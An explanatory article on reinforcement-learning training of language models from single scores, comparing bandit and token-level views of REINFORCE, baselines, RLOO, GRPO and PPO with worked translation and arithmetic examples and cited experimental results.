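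The policy has three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, one for each of these probabilities. The softmax function turns each number into a probability, with the alternative word's number fixed at 0. Raising a makes "not" more likely as the first word, raising b makes "good" more likely after "not", and raising c makes "good" more likely after "good". The last three columns show how fast the log-probability of each output rises with a, b and c. If the policy wrote the word that a number makes more likely, the rate is 1 minus that word's probability, and if it wrote the alternative, the rate is minus that same probability.

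| Output | Probability | Reward | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| not not | 0.30 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| good not | 0.08 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| good good | 0.32 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

A bandit learner treats each of the four outputs as an arm. The expected reward is 0.30 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.34. The gradient for a is 0.30 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.096, and the same calculation gives 0.15 for b and −0.032 for c.

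We can also do the calculation word by word. After "not", the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After "good", it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. From the start, it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, as before. The gradient for a weights each first word by the expected reward after it, so it is again 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.096.

In training, the learner gets one sample instead of the whole table. Suppose the policy generates "not good" and the reward is 1. The bandit update is the reward times the gradient of log 0.30, which is 0.4 for a and 0.5 for b. The word-by-word update gives the same total by multiplying the reward by each word's gradient and adding the results. The gradient of log 0.6 contributes 0.4 for a, and the gradient of log 0.5 contributes 0.5 for b.

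### What breaks the equivalence

Real training programs often depart from the three conditions or add to the basic update. Some additions change individual updates but not their average, while others change what the training maximises.

Intermediate rewards belong to the milder kind. Suppose a checker gives 0.2 if the first word is "not", and then 1 for the complete output "not good". A bandit learner receives only the total, 1.2, and multiplies the terms for both words by it. A learner that receives the rewards separately multiplies the term for "good" by 1 only, because that word came too late to earn the 0.2. The two updates are the same on average. After "not", the policy writes "good" half the time and "not" half the time, and the extra 0.2 pushes towards "good" in the first case and equally hard away from it in the second.

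He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove a general version. If the score of a text is the sum of its tokens' rewards, even if those rewards are unknown, then the score alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that is right on average. The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because an unbiased estimate can still need a great many samples.

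Chat-model training commonly has intermediate rewards of this sort. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and can calculate it for each token as the logarithm of the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. These penalties add up to the same log ratio for the whole text, so Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, combine them into one reward and treat the text as a single action.

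A baseline that depends on the prefix also leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the possible next words always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore cancel. In the example, a bandit learner could subtract the expected reward for the input, 0.34, and multiply both words' terms by 0.66 after "not good". A learner that works word by word can subtract 0.34 for the first word and 0.5 for the second, which is the expected reward once "not" has been generated. The update for b then falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Only the word-by-word description allows such a baseline, which in practice comes from a value function, a model that estimates future reward from a partial text.

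Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether treating each token as an action helps when a reward model scores only complete answers. They trained models to write summaries and hold conversations, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference answers. One version of REINFORCE treated the whole text as a single action and subtracted a running average of past rewards from each reward. Another treated each token as an action and learned a baseline for each prefix. The table also includes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the token-level algorithm that became standard with early chat models.

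| Share of comparisons won (%) | Summaries, Pythia | Conversation, Pythia | Conversation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text as one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Each token as an action | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The first two rows are close, as expected of two estimates of the same gradient. PPO makes further changes, including replacing part of the actual reward with value estimates, which can bias the gradient. Its Llama answers also averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for the single-action version, so poor tuning may explain part of that gap. The comparison supports the simpler description for this kind of task but is weaker evidence about PPO in general.

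Discounting changes the goal. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 100 tokens is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, while an equally correct answer of 500 tokens is worth less than 0.01. Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a simple way to keep answers short, but nearly all the training programs they surveyed set γ to 1. A bandit learner could get the same effect by shrinking each text's reward according to its length, since the exact gradient multiplies every token's term by the same γ^(T−1). Some algorithms use a different factor. REINFORCE++, as Cai presents it, multiplies the final reward by γ^(T−t) at position t, so early tokens receive weaker updates than late ones, and the result matches neither the discounted nor the undiscounted goal.

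Token-level clipping matters once the policy has moved away from the version that generated the texts. To save time, developers often sample a large batch and take several training steps on it. They correct for the growing difference between the two policies by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when sampled. For a whole text, this ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, but most algorithms apply each token's ratio separately. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that the token version is a first-order approximation, which replaces the product with 1 plus the sum of the token ratios' small deviations from 1. If every token has become 1 percent more probable, a text of 100 tokens has a true ratio of 2.7 and an approximate one of 2. At 1,000 tokens, the values are about 21,000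 and 11. Programs avoid the exact ratio because a single text with such a large weight could outweigh the rest of the batch.

At sampling, every ratio is 1 and the token version has the true gradient, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states. Clipping then limits how far the policy can move. A typical rule stops raising a token's probability once its ratio exceeds 1.2. Suppose that training on "not good" has raised the probability of "not" from 0.6 to 0.75 and that of "good" after it from 0.5 to 0.55. The ratios are 1.25 and 1.1, so the next step raises only the probability of "good". A bandit learner has a single ratio for the whole text, 1.375, so it would stop raising both probabilities.

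This matters more when the samples are older. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in a typical batch, and removing it did no harm. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the basic gradient with ratio corrections was the most stable method when the samples were fresh, but that clipping became essential when they took several steps on each batch. Even fresh samples may not satisfy the conditions exactly, because developers usually generate texts with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

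The equivalence fails in a more basic way when the model receives replies from outside. If a user or a search engine replies partway through, the next state depends on something the policy did not write, and the policy can adapt the rest of its output to the reply. The complete record is no longer a single action chosen at the start. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) handles this with two levels. At the upper level, each of the model's turns is one action with its own reward, and at the lower level, each token within a turn is an action.

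### One procedure, several names

Researchers call the same procedure bandit learning, after the task, or reinforcement learning, after the algorithm. According to Kreutzer, the best-known bandit algorithms do not scale to exponentially many possible translations and offer no useful guarantees there. Translation researchers therefore applied REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to a bandit problem. Kreutzer's 2017 joint article and her 2020 thesis both train neural translation systems with policy gradients on one score per sentence, but the article has "bandit" in its title and the thesis has "reinforcement learning".

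The name became disputed when developers began to credit reinforcement learning with new reasoning abilities. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that training models such as DeepSeek-R1 is a contextual bandit problem written as a Markov decision process, because it assumes that the state is just the list of past actions and that the final reward can be spread evenly over the tokens. From these assumptions they derive that GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, sorted by a verifier. In their experiments on GSM8K and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, such fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

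Their reading of the task as a bandit problem is correct under the three conditions, but spreading the reward evenly across tokens requires no extra assumption, because the exact gradient already multiplies every token's term by the same final reward. GRPO as they write it also divides each answer's total by its length, which neither description requires. Calling their version of fine-tuning "supervised" is also not quite accurate. It learns from failed answers as well as correct ones, takes all of them from the current model and needs a verifier, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning imitates gold outputs.

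Samineni and colleagues also suggest that such training may only refine abilities the model already had. That may be true, but it does not follow from the equivalence. Every policy has the same expected reward under both descriptions, so the best policy is the same too, and calling the task a bandit problem does not lower the limit of what training could achieve.

Cai goes further and calls it a common misconception to treat training on human preferences as full reinforcement learning, since the prompts come from a fixed dataset and no answer affects the next prompt. This is right about the prompts, but within an answer, each token changes the state in which the policy picks the next one. The token-level description is therefore a valid, though unusually simple, Markov decision process.

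Other researchers use the bandit description as a guide to simpler methods. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, reduced training to one answer per question, with the raw pass or fail as the reward. On GSM8K, three small models solved at most 2 percent of test problems before training and between 45 and 60 percent after. On MATH, a harder set, the gains were 5, 18 and 0 percentage points. The near-zero starting scores on school-level problems suggest that the models at first failed to give answers in the expected form, so some of the improvement may be in format. The method also keeps GRPO's token-level ratios and clipping, so it is not a pure bandit algorithm.

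In this literature, "bandit" can also refer to problems unrelated to scoring texts. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers methods in which the arms are datasets or whole models, and the learner decides which of them should get more of the training resources. In *When Greedy Wins*, the language model itself plays a bandit game and is trained with reinforcement learning to play it well.

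A task can also fit the contextual bandit without giving bandit feedback in the strict sense. When GRPO samples 16 answers to one question, each answer is still a single choice with no effect on later questions, but the learner receives 16 rewards for the same input. Bandit theory calls this variant the multi-play bandit, in which the learner may pull several arms in one round.

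## How one score changes the model

A weak translation system can produce only three translations of "Das Haus ist klein". A user would score them as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Translation | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The horse is small | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The house is little | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The house is small | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The system's expected reward is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.46. Training should raise it, mainly by moving probability away from the "horse" translation. But the user reads and scores only one translation, so the learning algorithm has to adjust all three probabilities using a single number from the last column.

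### From the whole table to one sample

To keep the arithmetic short, let each translation have one adjustable number of its own, a logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability. The rewards are fixed and only the probabilities depend on the logits, so the gradient of the expected reward has the same form as in the bandit description:

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p(y) = \sum_y p(y)\, \big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y) \,\big]$$

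The algorithm samples one output, obtains its reward and calculates the bracketed term, which is an estimate of the gradient. A single estimate may be far from the gradient, but the estimates equal it on average.

As in the two-word example, the slope of log p(y) with respect to the output's own logit is 1 − p(y). With respect to each other logit, it is the negative of that output's probability. If the system writes "The horse is small", the slopes are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying them by the reward of 0.2 gives updates of 0.08, −0.06 and −0.02.

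Averaging over all three possible samples gives the exact gradient, which for each logit is

$$p(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

For the horse translation, this is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.46) = −0.156. For the other two, it is 0.102 and 0.054. An output becomes more probable if its reward is above average and less probable if it is below.

The calculation uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it. It therefore works with BLEU, which changes in jumps when one word replaces another, and with users' opinions, for which nobody has a formula. The algorithm does need the probability the model gave to its own output, and it has to choose outputs at random. A system that always showed its most probable translation would collect scores only for that translation, and the updates computed from them would not average to the gradient.

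Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that updates of this kind follow the gradient of expected reward, both when the reward is immediate and in some tasks where it comes later. His name for them, REINFORCE, is an acronym, which Lambert's textbook spells out as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In current notation,

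$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \gamma\, (r - b)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here γ is the nonnegative learning rate, or step size, not a discount factor. The "offset" b is a baseline subtracted from the reward, and the calculation above used b = 0.

### The learning loop

Kreutzer and colleagues built their translation experiments around this update. In each round, the algorithm

1. takes in a source sentence
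2. samples one translation from the current system, word by word
3. receives one score for that translation
4. multiplies the score by the gradient of the translation's log-probability and changes the parameters by a small step in that direction.

After the last round, the experimenters keep the version of the system that did best on held-out data, which may not be the final one. Sokolov and colleagues had used the same loop for a simpler, linear model. They proved that if the step size shrinks suitably, the loop converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a local peak rather than the best possible policy.

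A neural network computes token logits from shared parameters instead of storing a separate logit for each translation, so a score for one sentence also changes how the system translates others. This lets the system learn something general from one score per sentence, but a misleading score can also worsen its translations of other sentences.

### The same step with a gold output

If a translator supplied "The house is small" as the gold output, likelihood training would raise its log-probability. The table compares that update with three updates based on scores. The last column gives the expected reward, initially 0.46, after one step with a learning rate of 1.

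| Update | horse… small | house… little | house… small | New expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of expected reward | −0.156 | 0.102 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood, third output as gold | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| One sample (horse), no baseline | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| One sample (horse), baseline 0.46 | −0.104 | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0.49 |

Likelihood training again pushes down the acceptable alternative, "The house is little", while the exact gradient of expected reward pushes it up. But likelihood training on the gold output raises the logit of the best translation, "The house is small", by 0.9. The exact gradient raises it by only 0.054, which is less than it raises "The house is little". This is because the exact gradient includes the factor p(y), which gives little weight to outputs the system rarely writes. If "The house is small" had a probability of 0.001,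 the likelihood push would be 0.999 and the average push from scores would be below 0.001. Training on scores therefore works best when it starts from a system that already produces good outputs fairly often.

If the system samples "The house is small", the reward of 1 gives an update of −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9, the same as the likelihood update. Likelihood training is equivalent to REINFORCE without a baseline if a translator chooses the output and it always scores 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, extends this observation to a family of training methods. Each method multiplies the gradient of a text's log-probability by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they set the coefficient, which is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning.

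### Noise and baselines

The third row of the table shows a step in the wrong direction. The user gave the horse a poor score, but 0.2 is positive, so the update makes the horse more probable and the expected reward falls. This happens in six rounds out of ten. The other two samples correct it with much larger steps, of −0.48, 0.56 and −0.08 for "little", and −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9 for "small". Weighted by their probabilities, the three updates add up to the exact gradient, but over only a few steps the updates may not average out to it.

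Variance measures this noise as the average squared distance between a sampled update and the exact gradient. Without a baseline, the variance is 0.26. The typical error is its square root, 0.51, while the gradient's length is only 0.19.

Subtracting the expected reward, 0.46, as a baseline changes the horse's score to 0.2 − 0.46 = −0.26, and the update changes sign, becoming −0.104, 0.078 and 0.026. One poor score now moves all three logits in the right direction. As before, the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the slopes for each logit average to zero. For the first logit, the average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0. The variance falls from 0.26 to 0.039. The learner would have to average about 690 samples without the baseline, and 105 with it, to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the gradient's length.

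A baseline matters even more when the scores are far from zero. If the user gave 10.2, 10.8 and 11 instead, the exact gradient would be the same, but the variance without a baseline would rise to about 62. The choice between a reward and a loss also affects the variance. Sokolov and colleagues minimised a loss of 1 − BLEU, which is the same as maximising BLEU with a baseline of 1. With the original scores, a baseline of 1 gives a variance of 0.07.

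The expected reward for the input is a good baseline but not quite the best, although Xu and Ding (2025) call it optimal in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. A baseline of 0.67 would reduce the variance in the example to 0.015, because the rarer outputs have the steepest slopes, contribute most of the noise and here also have the highest rewards. The baseline doesn't need to be precise, since any value between 0 and 1.35 would reduce the noise in this example. This helps explain why rough estimates are useful in practice.

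Statisticians know the baseline as a control variate. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity X, they find a second quantity Y that tends to rise and fall with X and whose average they already know. They then use X − c(Y − average of Y), which has the same average as X and a variance of

$$\text{Var}(X) + c^2\, \text{Var}(Y) - 2c\, \text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The last term, the covariance, measures how much X and Y vary together. When it is large enough, the total is smaller than the variance of X alone. In REINFORCE, X is the sampled update and Y is the baseline times the gradient of the log-probability, whose average is zero.

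### Learning to translate from simulated scores

Kreutzer and colleagues started with a French-to-English system that could already translate European Parliament text competently after likelihood training on 1.6 million sentence pairs from that domain. They adapted it to news commentary and TED talks using one simulated score per sampled translation. The score was gGLEU, a relative of BLEU suited to single sentences. It is the number of runs of words that the translation shares with the reference, divided by the total number of runs in either the translation or the reference, whichever gives the lower result. Counting runs of up to four words, "The house is little" shares 6 of 10 with "The house is small", so its score is 0.6. Its BLEU score without smoothing would be zero.

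They compared plain REINFORCE with two control variates. One was the average of all rewards so far, which serves as a single baseline for every sentence. The other, the score-function control variate, estimates the best value of c separately for each parameter. These are the BLEU scores of the versions that split rare words into smaller pieces, averaged over two runs:

| System | News commentary | TED talks |
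|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| REINFORCE, no control variate | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| REINFORCE, score-function control variate | 30.20 | 28.51 |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 31.28 | 30.24 |

More than a quarter of each gain in the last row (4.08 and 5.89 points) came from the average-reward baseline, which takes almost no computation. The score-function method has the better theoretical justification but made hardly any difference, perhaps because estimating a separate c for every parameter is itself noisy.

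For news commentary, ordinary fine-tuning on the reference translations reached 33.31, so training on scores achieved about two thirds of the gain available from references. Counting repeats, fine-tuning processed about 160,000 sentences, while REINFORCE with the average-reward baseline processed about 755,000. The news training set had only 40,000 different sentences, so the simulated user scored roughly 19 translations of each, which is more than any website could ask of its customers.

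The experimenters also used reference translations of 1,000 held-out news sentences to tune the step size and choose the best version of the system. A developer without references would need another way to make these choices, such as the average score from users.

Learning from scores harmed the system's original abilities less than fine-tuning on news references did. Its BLEU on parliamentary text fell from 31.81 to 29.88 after learning from scores and to 27.14 after fine-tuning. The system trained on scores had also adapted less to news, which may account for some of the difference.

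Many researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, where the model chooses among thousands of possible words at every step. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute those failures to random or weak starting models. They argue that large, erratic updates are less likely with a pretrained model because it concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. The translation results fit this account, since the system could already translate before it received its first score.

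### Several outputs for the same input

An average score over all sentences is a crude baseline because some sentences are harder to translate than others. If the algorithm can get scores for several translations of the same sentence, it can compare them with one another.

Minimum risk training, an older method, does this with a reference translation at hand. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of a sentence, removed duplicates and added the reference to form a set S. They then rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to 1 within the set,

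$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

where α controls how strongly the probable translations dominate. Training minimises the average loss under Q, or equivalently maximises the average reward. With 100 samples the method worked well, and more brought no significant improvement.

In the three-output example, suppose the set contains the sampled horse sentence and the reference, "The house is small", with α = 1. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, and the average reward within the set is 0.31. The update is −0.098 for the horse sentence and 0.098 for the reference. "The house is little" is not in the set, so it does not enter the calculation. The update for the reference is nearly twice what the exact gradient gives, because the reference is in every set even when the system would rarely have generated it. Minimum risk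 training therefore uses the reference both to score the samples and as a candidate.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no gold output. It samples k outputs for the same input and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big( r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j \Big) \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Leaving an output's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives a short proof. Because the samples are independent, the average of one sample's reward times another's log-probability gradient is the product of the two separate averages. The average gradient of a log-probability is zero, so the product is zero and the baseline adds no bias. Averaging the updates from several samples also reduces noise directly.

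Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses the average of the whole group, including the output's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

The result, A, is the advantage of output i, and every token in that output receives it. Computing the advantage this way was originally meant to save memory, because PPO takes its baseline from a value function, typically a second network about as large as the generator.

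If the translation system samples the horse twice and "The house is little" once, the methods assign these advantages:

| Sampled output | Reward | RLOO | Group mean only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horse is small | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.71 |
| The horse is small | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.71 |
| The house is little | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.41 |

All three columns lead to updates in the same direction. Each update lowers the logit of the "horse" output and raises that of the "little" output by the same amount, which is 0.2 in RLOO. The logit of "The house is small" does not change in this round because that output was not sampled.

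Subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage times (k − 1)/k. This factor is two thirds for three samples and 0.98 for the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used. Including an output's own reward in the mean therefore shortens the step only slightly, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also predicts at most a modest difference between RLOO and GRPO at reasonable group sizes.

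GRPO divides each output's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and divides the output's contribution to the update by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions distort the training objective. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens have the same advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer but only −0.001 in the long one. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Developers had often taken the growing length of answers during training as a sign of deeper reasoning, but some of it may come from this division by length. When Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, in a version called Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall.

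Whether to keep dividing by the standard deviation is less clear. For pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the division gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a result that, with large groups and no clipping, GRPO is RLOO with each question's success rate replaced by 2 arcsin √q in the objective. The slope of that function is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 10 at 1 percent, so a small gain on the harder question counts about five times as much. Lambert's textbook partly defends this weighting, because a rare correct answer to a hard question can be the most valuable one in a batch. But the slope is also about 10 at 99 percent, so a small gain on a question the model nearly always solves gets the same extra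 weight.

### When nobody can score the same input again

These methods assume a reward that the algorithm can query repeatedly. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions, so one pass with 64 answers to each would require some 9 million scores. A reward model or a verifier can supply that many, but the shopper in Madrid would run out of patience. Also, once she has read a clear version of the product title, she knows what the product is, so her opinion of a garbled version no longer measures how well it would have informed her on its own. If her feedback is a purchase, she gives it only once.

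Xu and Ding sample only one answer each time a question is visited. Their method stores an estimate of the success rate for each question and uses it as the baseline. After each attempt, the estimate moves part of the way towards the new reward. If the stored value is 0.46, the new reward is 0.2 and the rate of adjustment is 0.1, the value becomes 0.434. The policy update uses the old value, so an answer's own score never enters its baseline. When the policy has changed a lot since the last visit, the method gives past results less weight.

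On five difficult mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher when trained with this method than with GRPO. The stored baseline may not account for all of the gain, because the method also chooses questions of intermediate difficulty more often and rescales the advantages across the whole batch. The method still depends on seeing the same questions many times. A product title that one customer reads once has no earlier scores to store, so the practical baselines are an average over all inputs or a model's prediction of the score from the input.

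A user may, however, be able to compare two translations. With two samples, the RLOO formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_1 - r_2)\,\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

The algorithm uses only the difference between the two translations' rewards, so it does not matter whether the sentence was easy or the user generous. If the user says only which translation is better, the algorithm can set the difference to 1 or −1.

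Sokolov and colleagues tried a cruder comparison. They translated each sentence with the current parameters and with slightly altered ones, and kept the alteration if its translation was better. This reached 27.3 BLEU on news commentary, compared with 27.1 for single scores. Kreutzer and colleagues sampled one translation normally and a second with one word drawn from the system's less likely choices, then trained the system to rank such pairs correctly. The system learned ten to a hundred times faster than with single scores but stopped improving much earlier, gaining at most 1.79 points on news and 0.26 on TED talks. When the feedback showed only which translation was better, not by how much, the gain on news fell only slightly, to 1.72 points.

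## Which words earned the score: one reward for the whole text or a value for each token

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all apply one number to every token of a text. If a user gives one star to a twenty-word translation in which only "horse" is wrong, training makes all twenty words less likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output caused its score. A learner can use the same number for every token and rely on many texts to average out the errors in credit, or it can estimate the value of each prefix, meaning the reward to expect from that point on, and credit each token with the change in value it causes.

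### One slip in a three-step solution

Suppose a model has to work out how much change Ana gets from a 50-euro note when she buys 14 pens at 3 euros each. It writes that the pens cost 14 × 3 euros, that 14 × 3 is 52, and that Ana is therefore 2 euros short. The right answer is 8 euros of change, so the reward is 0.

The model solves this problem in half of its attempts, so the value at the start is 0.5. Of the attempts that begin by setting up the multiplication, 80 percent succeed. Of the attempts that set it up and then write 52, only 10 percent succeed, because the model seldom rechecks its arithmetic.

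| Step | Value before | Value after | Change in value | Bandit view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up 14 × 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Writes 52 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Concludes that Ana is 2 euros short | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

In the bandit view, every token gets −0.5, which is the reward of 0 minus the 0.5 expected at the start. The three changes in value also add up to −0.5, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

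The bandit view gives a correct first step a negative score here, but its scores are right on average. Of 100 attempts that set up the multiplication, 80 succeed and give that step +0.5, while 20 fail and give it −0.5. The average is +0.3, the same as the change in value. For the slip, the bandit view averages 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 instead of −0.7. The difference of 0.3 is harmless because it applies equally to everything else the model could have written at that point, so it cancels, like any baseline.

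The bandit view makes credit noisy. The credit for the first step is either +0.5 or −0.5 on each attempt, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Bringing the typical error down to a tenth of the true credit takes about 180 attempts that contain this step. With exact values, it would take one. The noise grows with the length of the text, because a token's credit also depends on chance in everything written after it, and it grows further over the turns of a conversation.

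In practice, the learner doesn't know the values. It could estimate the 0.8 by having the model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the successes. Doing this for every token of a long answer would take a huge amount of computation, and it would be impossible if each score had to come from a user.

### PPO's value function

PPO estimates the values with its value function, also called the critic. Training moves the critic's estimate for each prefix of a sampled text towards that text's final reward. All three prefixes in Ana's problem therefore get a target of 0, including the one that ends with the correct multiplication. The critic can learn that this prefix has a value of 0.8 only from other attempts that begin similarly and succeed.

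PPO then computes each token's advantage by a rule called generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here δ is the change in value at a token, counting the final reward as the value after the last token, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, a token's credit is its own change in value. With λ = 1, the credit also includes all later changes in full, so it equals the final reward minus the value just before the token.

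| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up 14 × 3 | +0.30 | −0.08 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Writes 52 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Concludes that Ana is 2 euros short | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A low λ reduces the noise, but it can introduce bias, an error that remains however many samples the learner collects. Suppose the critic fails to detect the slip and estimates the value after "52" at 0.7 instead of 0.1. With λ = 0, writing 52 gets a credit of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 in every attempt. With λ = 1, its credit is the final reward minus 0.8, which averages −0.7 whatever the critic estimates for later prefixes. A low λ therefore depends on the critic being accurate, while a high λ uses the critic only as a baseline, where its mistakes add noise but no bias.

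Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, first tried a critic that estimated the value of every possible next word. This would have let the translation system learn about words it had not written, but they could not get reasonable results. Others had made a similar critic work, but that critic had access to the reference translation and received a reward after every word. With one rating at the end and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, such a critic often overestimates the value of words the system has rarely tried. They settled on a critic that estimates one value per prefix, and each word's credit is the rating minus that value, as with λ = 1.

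The German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems were trained first on reference translations of TED talks, then on one simulated rating, a sentence-level BLEU score, for each of about 165,000 sentences. Training on the ratings raised BLEU on unseen talks by 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese. One pass through the reference translations of the same sentences raised it by 1.5 and 1.2. The gains are similar, but the comparison favours the ratings because the systems had already seen more than 95 percent of these sentences with their references.

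Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the ratings to make them more like people's. Rounding them to six levels did no harm, and the systems improved even when every rating was 0 or 1. Making the ratings harsher or more generous reduced the gain in the sampled translations' scores by less than a tenth at most settings. Random disagreement did more damage. In a set of 7,200 sentences that several people had rated, a translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person, and noise of that size reduced the gain by about 30 percent. Every experiment used a critic, so the results show that the combination still works with human-like ratings, but not how much the word-level credit contributed.

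### How much the choice of action matters

Ahmadian and colleagues compared whole-text and token-level REINFORCE, as described earlier, in a larger experiment that also tested RLOO. The Pythia model had 6.9 billion parameters and the Llama model had 7 billion. They trained the reward models on 93,000 human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and 112,000 for conversation, and tested each method on 1,000 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

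On the summaries, RLOO with four samples per prompt won 77.9 percent of comparisons and PPO won 67.6 percent. RLOO treats the whole text as one action and PPO treats each token as one, so it is tempting to credit the gap of 10.3 points to that choice. But the methods also differ in other ways, and the intermediate versions in the experiment make it possible to separate them:

| | Summaries, Pythia | Conversation, Pythia | Conversation, Llama |
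|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, win rate (%) | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Replace PPO with token-level REINFORCE | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Treat the whole text as one action | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Use two samples per prompt (RLOO) | +3.5 | +9.7 | +6.9 |
| Use four samples per prompt | +3.7 | −3.9 | +1.9 |
| RLOO with four samples, win rate (%) | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The choice of action accounts for 0.3 of the 10.3 points on summaries. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 70 percent typically varies by about 1.4 points by chance, so the true effect could be zero. Even the 3.0 points for Llama could be due to chance. That row also includes the change from a learned baseline to a running average.

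Extra samples explain most of the gap on summaries, though they take more computing time. How the learner uses the samples also matters. A method that fine-tuned the model on just the best of the four summaries reached only 73.2 percent, because it learned nothing from the other three.

The step from PPO to plain REINFORCE varies most, from 2.8 to 20.3 points, and is the hardest to interpret because it combines the effects of clipping, the critic and tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and report no search over PPO's many other settings.

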